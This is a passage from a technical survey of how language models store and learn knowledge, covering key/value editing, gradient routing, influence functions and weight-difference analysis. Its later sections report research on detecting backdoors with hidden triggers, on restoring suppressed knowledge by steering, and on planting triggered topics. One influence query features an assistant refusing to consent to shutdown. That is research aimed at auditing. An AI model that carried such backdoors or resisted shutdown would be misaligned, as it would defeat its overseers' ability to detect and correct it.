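Grafting starts from changes that unrestricted training has made. Researchers can also freeze most of the model before training and see what the remaining weights can learn. In *Empirical Study on Updating Key-Value Memories in Transformer Feed-forward Layers*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained only the keys of MLP layers in some experiments and only the values in others. To make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Seattle, for example, training can change the values of neurons that promote "Paris", or change keys so that neurons that already promote "Seattle" become active.

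The experiments used ordinary backpropagation to insert facts, with the same optimiser settings in both cases. Every CounterFact edit succeeded on its own prompt, but the edits differed in how well they carried over to paraphrases and how much they disturbed other facts.

| Model and number of edits | Weights trained | Succeeds on paraphrases (%) | Other facts stay correct (%) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
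| GPT-2 XL, one edit | Values | 71.0 | 68.3 | 77.5 |
| GPT-2 XL, one edit | Keys | 83.8 | 66.2 | 81.0 |
| GPT-2 XL, ten edits | Values | 45.5 | 66.7 | 63.9 |
| GPT-2 XL, ten edits | Keys | 57.1 | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| GPT-J, one edit | Values | 98.2 | 6.0 | 16.2 |
| GPT-J, one edit | Keys | 98.4 | 28.9 | 54.8 |

The combined score is the harmonic mean of success on the edited prompt and the two measures shown, so one very low value lowers it a lot. Training the keys gave a higher combined score than training the values in all three cases, and in three more with zsRE, a set of factual questions. But for single edits in GPT-2 XL, training the values did slightly less damage to other facts.

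Qiu and colleagues suggest that controlling when a model uses its stored knowledge is easier than rewriting the knowledge, because changing a key affects only how strongly its neuron responds, while changing a value requires finding the right new vector. The results fit this explanation but could also reflect the training settings. An edit to GPT-J's value matrix left only 6% of other facts correct, which suggests that the steps were too large for that matrix. ROME also edits only the value matrix but left most neighbouring facts in GPT-2 XL correct, so a carefully chosen change to the values can evidently store a new fact without that much damage.

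The team also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with LoRA, adding trainable matrices to only one kind of weight matrix at a time. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks learned together. The team used MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, after separate training on following instructions.

| Matrices with trainable additions | Six tasks, rank 8 (%) | Six tasks, rank 16 (%) | MMLU, rank 8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
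| Two of the attention matrices | 59.6 | 62.9 | 46.8 |
| Down (values) | 63.0 | 59.8 | 46.3 |
| Gate (keys) | 68.1 | 67.0 | 46.8 |
| Up (keys) | 68.3 | 68.2 | 47.0 |

Keys again did better than values on average, but the results varied a lot between tasks. At rank 8, about four fifths of the keys' lead came from QNLI, the task of judging whether a sentence answers a question. Values scored more than ten points higher than keys on sorting news posts by topic. Doubling the rank lowered the average score for values, which extra capacity alone shouldn't do, so some of these differences are probably noise.

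These scores are also weak evidence of where a model stores new facts. The six tasks mostly test reading and reasoning, and a model can improve on them by using existing knowledge better. On MMLU, the choice of matrix made almost no difference.

### Training only the MLP layers

If MLP layers are the natural place for knowledge, training only those layers should work nearly as well as training the whole model. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) report such a result for mathematics in *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances*. They trained models on explicit statements of theorems instead of problems with worked solutions. Each statement covered when the theorem applies, how its terms map to the objects in a problem, and what follows. They applied LoRA to either all layers or only the MLP layers.

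| Model | Test | Before training (%) | All layers (%) | MLP layers only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | MATH-500 | 30.6 | 39.4 | 38.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | 40.4 | 45.2 | 43.0 |
| Mistral 7B | MATH-500 | 40.6 | 55.0 | 54.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | GeoQA | 36.0 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | GeoQA | 49.5 | 66.9 | 69.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | GeoQA | 23.2 | 35.7 | 36.7 |

On MATH-500, which has 500 competition-style problems, freezing attention lowered scores by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points. Across all six mathematics tests and the three language models, each method scored higher in nine of the 18 comparisons. On GeoQA, which poses geometry problems with diagrams, training only the MLP layers was better for all three models, although the training data contained only text. The 20.27-point gain reported in the abstract for Qwen2.5-VL 7B comes from training only the MLP layers.

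Peng and colleagues take the results as evidence that MLP layers are the main place where models store rules of reasoning. But their main comparison has no model trained with LoRA on attention alone, so one can't tell whether the MLP layers are special or whether almost any large set of weights would have been enough. Qiu and colleagues' MMLU scores give reason to doubt that the MLP layers are special, because training two attention matrices did as well as training most of the MLP matrices.

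A failed attention-only run would strengthen the case, but it still wouldn't show where unrestricted training puts the knowledge. Panigrahi and colleagues trained only the biases of RoBERTa-base, about 0.1% of its weights, and reached 87.8% on QNLI, compared with 88.0% when they trained the whole model. Training the biases is therefore enough to learn this task. But when they fine-tuned all the weights and copied only the biases into the pretrained model, little of the new skill transferred, so unrestricted training had used other weights. Similarly, Hase and colleagues successfully edited facts at layers where tracing shows little effect, so a successful edit at a layer doesn't show that the fact was stored there.

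Restricted training does show which weights one can leave unchanged in practice. For the theorem training, these seem to be the attention weights. The tests covered only mathematical problems, so it is unknown how much the restriction harms other skills.

### Routing gradients to chosen weights

Freezing weights restricts all the training data in the same way. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, let the restriction depend on the text, so that a model can learn one topic in one group of weights and everything else in another. The forward pass is unchanged. In the backward pass, they multiply the gradient by factors that they choose for each training example:

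$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u} \alpha_{(v,u)}\, \frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\, \frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

Here *v* is any intermediate number the network computes, the sum runs over the numbers *u* that depend directly on it, and *α* is the chosen factor for the path between them. If every factor is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation, while a factor of 0 blocks the gradient along that path.

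If a weight matrix has the input (1, 2) and the error vector (3, −1), its gradient has the rows (3, −1) and (6, −2). Blocking the first entry of the error vector, by setting it to zero, changes the rows to (0, −1) and (0, −2). This token then changes only the weights that lead to the second entry of the output.

Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter language model with 20 layers. Wherever the next word was "California", they blocked the gradient in layers 6 to 18 for every entry of the residual stream except one. After training, the output embeddings most closely aligned with this entry were those for "California" and its variants, followed by other states such as Oregon and Texas, and by "Sacramento". Adding a single number to the entry made the model write about California. Although the restriction applied only to "California", related words also became associated with this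 entry, an effect the team calls absorption.

The form of the gradient suggests how absorption could work. Once the chosen entry helps predict "California", it may also help with "Sacramento", reducing the error there. Smaller errors lead to smaller updates, so the rest of the model is less likely to learn the same association too.

Cloud and colleagues then used routing to make knowledge removable. They divided a collection of children's stories into those that mention forests, trees or woodland, about 20% of the total, and all the others. Their method has three steps:

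- **Expand.** Add neurons with random weights to chosen layers of the model.
- **Route.** Train the model from scratch. On selected tokens in the forest stories, lower the learning rate for the original part of those layers, to zero or even below, so that the added neurons do the learning.
- **Ablate.** Delete the added neurons, then briefly fine-tune the model on the other stories.

A negative learning rate changes the original weights to make their predictions on those tokens worse. The final fine-tuning is necessary because deleting the neurons also worsens the model's performance on stories unrelated to forests. The method also requires choosing what to remove before pretraining begins, so it can't be used on existing models.

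The obvious alternative is to filter the forest stories out of the training data, which works well if one can find them all. When only some of the stories had labels, gradient routing removed the knowledge more effectively than filtering and the other methods compared. Filtering leaves the unlabelled forest stories in the training data, so the model can still learn about forests from them. With gradient routing, absorption can draw at least some of that learning into the added neurons as well.

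The main comparison used a model with only 28 million parameters, though the team also applied the method to one with 700 million. "Forests" is also a broad topic, and separating it from the rest of a children's story is probably easier than separating one dangerous fact from ordinary chemistry. But deleting neurons after routing tests location better than most methods do, because the team chose the neurons before training began. Finding the right weights in a finished model is harder. Cloud and colleagues cite work by Lo and colleagues in which models quickly relearned a concept after researchers pruned the neurons for it.

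A model trained with gradient routing stores its knowledge about forests mostly in the added neurons because the training rule put it there. In an ordinary model, which has no such rule, the location of that knowledge depends on the architecture, the optimiser and the data.

### Moving MLP layers to other depths

One can also change which layers have an MLP, rather than control the gradients. In *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models*, Ikeda, Yano and colleagues (2025) pretrained models in which every layer had attention but only some had an MLP. They widened the remaining MLPs to keep the total number of parameters about the same. In a 12-layer model with just three MLPs, each had nearly 18,000 neurons instead of 4,480, about four times the usual width.

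They varied the number of wide MLP layers and placed them near the input, in the middle or near the output. For each test, they report the relative improvement over a standard model of the same size. If a standard model answers 30.0% of questions correctly, a 3% improvement raises this to 30.9%.

Concentrating the MLP weights in 10% to 30% of the layers usually hurt performance, with perplexity on Wikipedia text between 1.6% and 19.1% worse. Ikeda and colleagues attribute this to having fewer layers that can apply a non-linear function, which wider layers can't make up for. But in the 570-million-parameter model with 40 layers, some of these designs recalled more facts than the standard one when tested with questions from zsRE.

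Most models did slightly better than the standard design when 70% to 90% of their layers had MLPs. The next table gives results for the largest models, which had 1.2 billion parameters and MLPs in 70% of their 40 layers.

| Position of the MLP layers | Factual recall (%) | Perplexity on Wikipedia text (%) | Harder science questions (%) | Average of nine measures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the input upwards | +2.04 | +0.30 | −0.60 | +0.69 |
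| In the middle | +3.06 | +1.09 | −3.60 | +1.29 |
| Up to the output | +2.55 | −1.71 | +3.90 | +0.52 |

All figures are relative to the standard model, and a plus sign means better performance. The middle position did best on factual recall and on average, but it did worse than the standard model on the harder science questions and on a test of common sense.

Ikeda and colleagues conclude that the MLPs in the first and last few layers may be redundant. They also estimated each layer's importance by averaging the losses in every design that left out that layer's MLP. By this measure, the most useful MLPs were in layers 3 to 10 of 12, 7 to 18 of 24, and 5 to 28 of 40. The estimate is rough because it divides each loss equally among all the layers without an MLP, and because every design that removed some MLPs also widened others.

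The advantage of the middle position agrees loosely with causal tracing, but it is small. In the largest models, all three positions improved factual recall, and they differed by only about one percent. The best design also varied with model size. The 12-layer model did best with MLPs in the last 90% of its layers, while the 40-layer, 570-million-parameter model did best with them in the first 90%.

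The small differences are more informative about location than the ranking is. A model with no MLPs in its first 12 layers must store facts elsewhere, and it recalls them about as well as a model with none in its last 12. Some of those facts may be in the attention weights, which these experiments did not restrict. Even so, a fact that tracing or editing finds at one depth in a model probably does not have to be stored at that depth.

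## Working back from weights to training data

Someone who downloads a published model usually gets its weights but not its training text. The dual form would link each weight matrix to that text exactly, but it requires a record of every input and error vector from training, which nobody keeps. Researchers have therefore looked for estimates that need less information, sometimes only the final weights and a set of candidate texts.

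### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if one training text counted slightly more. The idea comes from the statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. Suppose training has found the weights *θ* with the lowest average loss over *N* texts. Now add the loss on one text *z* with a small extra weight *ε*:

$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i, \theta) + \varepsilon L(z, \theta)\right]$$

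At the old minimum the gradient of the average loss was zero. The extra term adds *ε*∇*L*(*z*), so the weights must move until the rest of the gradient cancels it. How fast the gradient changes as the weights move is given by the Hessian *H*, the table of all second derivatives of the average loss. The weights therefore move by about −*εH*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*), and the effect on any output *f*, such as the log probability of an answer, is *ε* times

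$$I_f(z) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \theta).$$

For example, a model with one weight *θ* might be trained on ten numbers, with the loss ½(*θ* − *y*)² for each number *y*. The best weight is the average of the numbers, say 3. For an eleventh number, *y* = 5, the gradient is −2 and *H* is 1, so the influence on the weight is 2. Adding one example means *ε* = 1/10, so the predicted change is 0.2 and the predicted weight is 3.2. This is slightly higher than the true new average, 35/11 ≈ 3.18.

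The inverse Hessian, *H*⁻¹, reduces the effect of directions in which the average loss rises steeply, because the other training texts would limit how far the weights move in those directions. Without *H*⁻¹, the formula would just compare two gradients.

For a model with 52 billion weights, *H* would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, made the calculation feasible for models of that size, which Anthropic had trained for research. They replaced *H* with an approximation that never has negative curvature, added a small constant to keep it invertible, and treated each weight matrix as independent of the others. They then needed only two tables for each matrix. *A* records how the matrix's inputs vary together, and *S* does the same for the error vectors at its output. For a matrix with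 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the two tables hold 17 million numbers, while the matrix's part of *H* would hold 16 trillion. Finally, they adjusted the estimated curvature in each direction to match real gradients. This correction gives the method its name, EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature).

Since the gradient of a matrix is a sum of outer products, the uncorrected version has a simple form. If a training token has the input *x* and error vector *δ*, and a token of the query has *x*′ and *δ*′, the training token raises the log probability of the query's answer through this matrix in proportion to

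$$(x' A^{-1} x^{\top})\,(\delta' S^{-1} \delta^{\top}).$$

Both the inputs and the errors have to match. The first factor is the dot product from the dual form, with a correction for common inputs similar to the correction by *C* in ROME.

Computing gradients for all the pretraining text would take as much computation as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues instead scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, or about 5 billion tokens, and compressed the gradients of their queries so that many queries could share one scan. They may well have missed texts more influential than the ones they found. They also measured influence only through MLP weights, partly because Meng and colleagues had traced facts there, so their results can't show how much of the learning happened in the attention layers.

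### Influence by layer and model size

Grosse and colleagues took the 500 most influential sequences for each of 50 queries and split their influence by layer. On average, the influence was spread almost evenly across the lower, middle and upper MLP layers of the 52-billion-parameter model.

For individual queries, influence looked less evenly spread across the layers. Most of it was in the upper layers for famous quotations and simple factual completions, and in the middle layers for arithmetic, programming and translation. For the query "Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index", the most influential training sequences for the lower and upper thirds of the layers both contained the name of the index. The most influential sequence for the middle third discussed consumer confidence, the trade deficit and other economic indicators without naming the index.

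Grosse and colleagues see this as agreeing with the work that placed knowledge in the middle layers, but it agrees only loosely, since influence for their simple factual queries peaked in the upper layers. That is closer to the late MLP layers that Nief and colleagues found for newly learned film casts. But influence, like the length of error vectors, measures something different from causal tracing, so the two need not peak in the same layers.

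The most influential training sequences depended heavily on model size. For a query in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down, the 810-million-parameter model's top 20 sequences shared short strings with the query, such as "continue existing", but had little to do with its meaning. In the largest model, the top sequence was a science fiction scene in which a ship's computer is reluctant to part from its crew, and the second described a man close to death in a desert. For an arithmetic problem about selling hair clips, the small model's top sequences included a court case about the clips on an elevator cable, while the large model's included a worked calculation of averages. In the smallest model, English texts had almost no influence on Korean and Turkish versions of two queries, but their influence grew with each larger model. For simple facts, even the small model's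 top sequences often stated the answer.

No single training text had much influence on an answer. On the scale that Grosse and colleagues use, an influence of 1 means that adding one more copy of a sequence to the training data would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. In the eight queries they plotted for the largest model, values above 0.1 were rare and none reached 1. Influence was spread broadly across sequences, except for well-known passages such as the Gettysburg Address, where the top sequences all contained the passage itself.

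The team also wrote training sentences about invented subjects and estimated the influence they would have. For the query "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", rewordings had high influence as long as the name came last. When the name came first, the influence dropped sharply. Deleting the words about the presidency then made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone. Swapping the order within pairs of English and Chinese sentences also reduced their influence on a translation query, by at least a factor of ten according to the paper, although in its printed example the value fell only from 0.116 to 0.030.

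This is another example of the reversal curse. The product of two factors above fits the earlier gradient-based explanation, because the reversed sentence's inputs and errors both differ from the query's.

### How far to trust the estimates

The derivation assumes that training has reached a unique minimum. Large models have many equally good settings of their weights, and developers stop training long before the loss stops falling. Several teams, including Basu and colleagues in 2021, found that influence estimates for neural networks poorly matched the results of retraining.

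Bae and colleagues replied in 2022 that the estimates approximate a different quantity fairly well, which they defined as the proximal Bregman response function. It describes how the finished weights would move if one trained them a little more on the text in question, with penalties for changing the model's other predictions or moving far from its present weights. They traced most of the original error to the two false assumptions. Grosse and colleagues tested EK-FAC against this new target on small networks and on their 810-million-parameter model. EK-FAC did about as well as an older, much slower method, and better than comparing gradients without correcting for curvature.

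The reply makes the calculation valid but changes the question. The calculation now estimates how a finished model would respond to one more reading of a text, which can differ from what the text did during training. In the experiments of Zucchet and colleagues, for example, models learned almost nothing about individual people until they had formed the right attention pattern. A biography that helped form it would have affected everything the model learned afterwards, but an influence estimate made at the end of training would probably miss that effect. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how well the new target captures such changes.

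The influence estimates for their assistant queries are also limited because they were computed for smaller pretrained models, while a larger, fine-tuned model wrote many of the answers. The estimates indicate which texts could have made such an answer available, but not how fine-tuning led to its selection.

### Logging every update

With a small enough model, researchers can more directly record the weight updates as they happen. *Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability*, a post from the SERI MATS research programme, describes doing this for language models with three layers and 12.2 million parameters. The models trained on a small set of Wikipedia articles with plain gradient descent, in batches of 20 passages of 35 tokens each. The log recorded how much each passage changed each weight, except in the embeddings and the output matrix, and filled 882 gigabytes.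 Logging whole batches had not worked, because the texts in a batch showed no recognisable relation to its update.

The analysis kept only the largest changes at each step, about 0.13% of the model's weights. For each of these weights, it looked for words that were unusually common in the passages that caused the changes. Weights from the same column of a matrix often turned up together, so the post treats each column as a neuron. This gives 1,200 neurons in the three layers, twice the number of hidden units, because it counts the columns of both MLP matrices.

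The weights of neuron 96 in the last layer's second matrix changed sharply when the training text contained "war", and also for a few other words such as "church" and "storm". To test the neuron's link to "war", the researchers set its weights to zero and looked at the 232 places in a sample where the model predicted "war" before or after zeroing them. The prediction changed in 56% of those places.

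In the examples given, removing the neuron changed the model's prediction from some other token to "war", so the neuron seems to have suppressed "war" where it didn't belong. The name also overstates how specific the neuron was to "war", because "film" flipped about as often. Still, the log revealed a neuron that average activations would not have, since it was not among those with the highest or lowest average activation for "war".

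The method flagged 46 neurons. The researchers found at least a partial link to particular words for 23 of them, all in the last layer. Some links were weak. For example, zeroing a neuron linked to sport in the log changed only 14% of the predictions involving "season". The researchers could not connect the changes in attention weights to any training text.

A bigger problem is that the search depends on large changes to single neurons. Suppose learning about war requires a change of length 1 in some direction. If the direction belongs to one neuron, that neuron's weight moves by 1 and stands out. If it is spread evenly over 100 neurons, each weight moves by 0.1 and may be hard to pick out from thousands of unrelated changes. Adding up the changes along the direction could reveal the overall change, but that requires already knowing the direction, which the log was supposed to help find.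 If trained models spread facts as widely as the memories that Garcia and colleagues constructed, a search for outliers would find the few facts concentrated in single neurons and miss most of what the model stores.

Scale is the other obstacle. The post estimates that a full log for GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters, would take 490 exabytes before compression.

### Choosing substitute training text

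For models fine-tuned from a public base, the difference between the two sets of weights is available without any log. Its direction depends on the training dataset, as Gueta and colleagues found. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, tried to work back from it to the data. (John Morris also led the measurement of capacity with random strings.)

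Their method, SELECT, doesn't reconstruct any text. It chooses texts from a public collection whose gradients, added together, would move the base model towards the fine-tuned one. With *θ*₀ for the base weights and *θ*_f for the fine-tuned ones, it looks for a set *B* that maximises

$$-\sum_{x \in B} \nabla L(x, \theta_0) \cdot (\theta_f - \theta_0).$$

The paper omits the minus sign that gradient descent requires. In classification tasks, the fine-tuned model labels the candidate texts. SELECT then adds texts one at a time, accounting for those already chosen. It repeats the comparison at points between the two models because gradients change during training. The method needs both sets of weights, and the authors assume that its user also knows how the developer trained the model.

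To test the selection, the team trained new models on the 1,000 chosen texts and compared them with models trained on random texts or on the original 10,000.

| Test | Random texts | SELECT | Original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, accuracy (%) | 65.6 | 80.1 | 88.3 |
| DBPedia, accuracy (%) | 40.2 | 59.9 | 88.0 |
| IMDB, accuracy (%) | 55.2 | 63.8 | 80.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, perplexity | 3.31 | 2.30 | 2.01 |
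| Llama 3.2 1B, perplexity | 4.15 | 2.61 | 2.15 |

SELECT always beat random choice, but it came close to the original data only on some tests. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama, a simpler rule based on perplexity did practically as well, at 2.63. Choosing the 1,000 texts that individually best matched the weight difference did worse than random choice on AG News, at 48.0%, probably because the texts were too similar. The absolute scores are a little optimistic because the team used a validation set to decide when to stop training on the selected texts, and someone without the original data might not have one.

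None of this recovers the training data. The texts selected for AG News were hardly closer in meaning to the originals than random texts were, with distances of 1.07 and 1.11 respectively. Replacing them all with original texts would have reduced the distance to about 0.69. Results improved as the team made the real data a larger share of the candidate collection, so SELECT may help locate a dataset that is already public.

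The method also provides no information about MLP layers, because it uses gradients from only the model's last layer. Grosse and colleagues warn against using only the last layer because they found that every part of the model contributes to influence in its own way.

### Directions in the weight difference

One can also use the weight difference to find out what a model learned to do, without looking for the text. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, applied the singular value decomposition, which Muon uses on gradients, to the change in each layer's second MLP matrix and attention output matrix:

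$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Here *W* multiplies a column of inputs from the left, *v*ᵢ is an input direction, *u*ᵢ is the matching output direction, and *σ*ᵢ is the strength of the pair. The 20 strongest output directions were kept from each matrix, or 40 per layer.

The form of the gradient makes it plausible that these directions reflect patterns in the fine-tuning data. If many fine-tuning examples contain the same unusual phrase and call for the same response, their updates have similar inputs and similar error vectors, so the updates add up to one strong outer product. Updates from varied text point in many directions and partly cancel.

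While the model is in use, the method measures how closely the vector at each token aligns with each direction and records the highest and lowest values. It flags any text that produces a value outside the previous range. After *n* − 1 texts, a new text from the same source has at most a 2 in *n* chance of setting a new high or low in a given direction, so with *t* directions the rate of false alarms is at most about 2*t*/*n*. For a 32-layer model with 1,280 directions, guaranteeing a rate of 1% from this bound alone would take 256,000 texts.

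Zhong and Raghunathan report a false alarm rate below 1% in their tests on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off. Across nine setups, the method flagged 93% to 100% of the outputs that followed a trigger. It was less reliable for models that developers had trained to forget a topic, detecting between 36.2% and 95.4% of relevant queries, depending on the model. Steering one such model with the directions partly restored the dangerous knowledge it had been trained to forget, so the training had suppressed at least some of that knowledge without erasing it.

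The method needs the base model, the fine-tuned model and some ordinary text, but no fine-tuning data. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the fine-tuned weights alone, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others. Monitoring also can't catch a backdoor until someone uses it.

They also searched published models for unknown behaviours and found directions for solving mathematical problems, using emoji and writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. For OLMo, whose fine-tuning data is public, they could find relevant examples in that data. The results aren't evidence for MLP layers over attention, because the method combines both. The single direction the paper uses to illustrate a backdoor comes from an attention output matrix.

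### Training a model to describe its changes

Someone still has to interpret a direction. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to get the fine-tuned model itself to describe its change in words. They made thousands of fine-tuned versions of one base model, each with a known change. They then trained a single LoRA adapter on all of them so that each version, with the adapter added, would correctly name the topic it had been trained on when asked. Finally, they tested the adapter on versions it had not been trained with.

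In the main test, each version had a hidden topic, such as American basketball, that came up only when the user's message began with a code starting with three particular digits. The team trained the adapter on 4,660 versions and tested it on 100 others. In another test, each version had learned from 100 invented news stories about one event, and the adapter had to elicit a headline that none of the stories contained. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 5.

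| | Topics, Qwen3-4B | News, Qwen3-4B | Topics, Gemma3-4B | News, Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 | 4.82 | 1.08 |
| Adapter trained on news | 1.22 | 4.22 | 1.16 | 4.56 |
| No adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.00 |

The adapter worked very well on the kind of change it had been trained on and was useless for the other kind. It was fairly flexible within the kind it knew. The topic adapter scored 4.66 when an invisible character replaced the code as the trigger. It also worked, though less well in Qwen3-4B, when fine-tuning had changed all the weights instead of adding a small LoRA. But a real fine-tuned model usually differs from its base in many ways, and an auditor wouldn't know which kind of change to train for. The method also demands a lot of access, because the auditor has to make thousands of labelled versions of each base model.

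When Goel and colleagues trained the adapter to report the three-digit trigger instead of the topic, it got none of 100 right in any of five models, which is no better than guessing. They suggest that a model can reveal a behaviour by producing some of it, but that naming the trigger requires working backwards from a detector to the input it detects. The difference may also reflect how training changes an MLP layer. The changed weights promote the topic in the layer's output, and the logit lens can often translate such output directions into words. The trigger is a pattern in the layer's inputs, which is harder to turn back into text.

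Goel and colleagues leave open whether the adapter responds to the changed weights or only to the hidden states they produce. Both the adapter and the planted changes affect attention matrices as well as MLP matrices, so a correct answer doesn't show which matrices held the topic.
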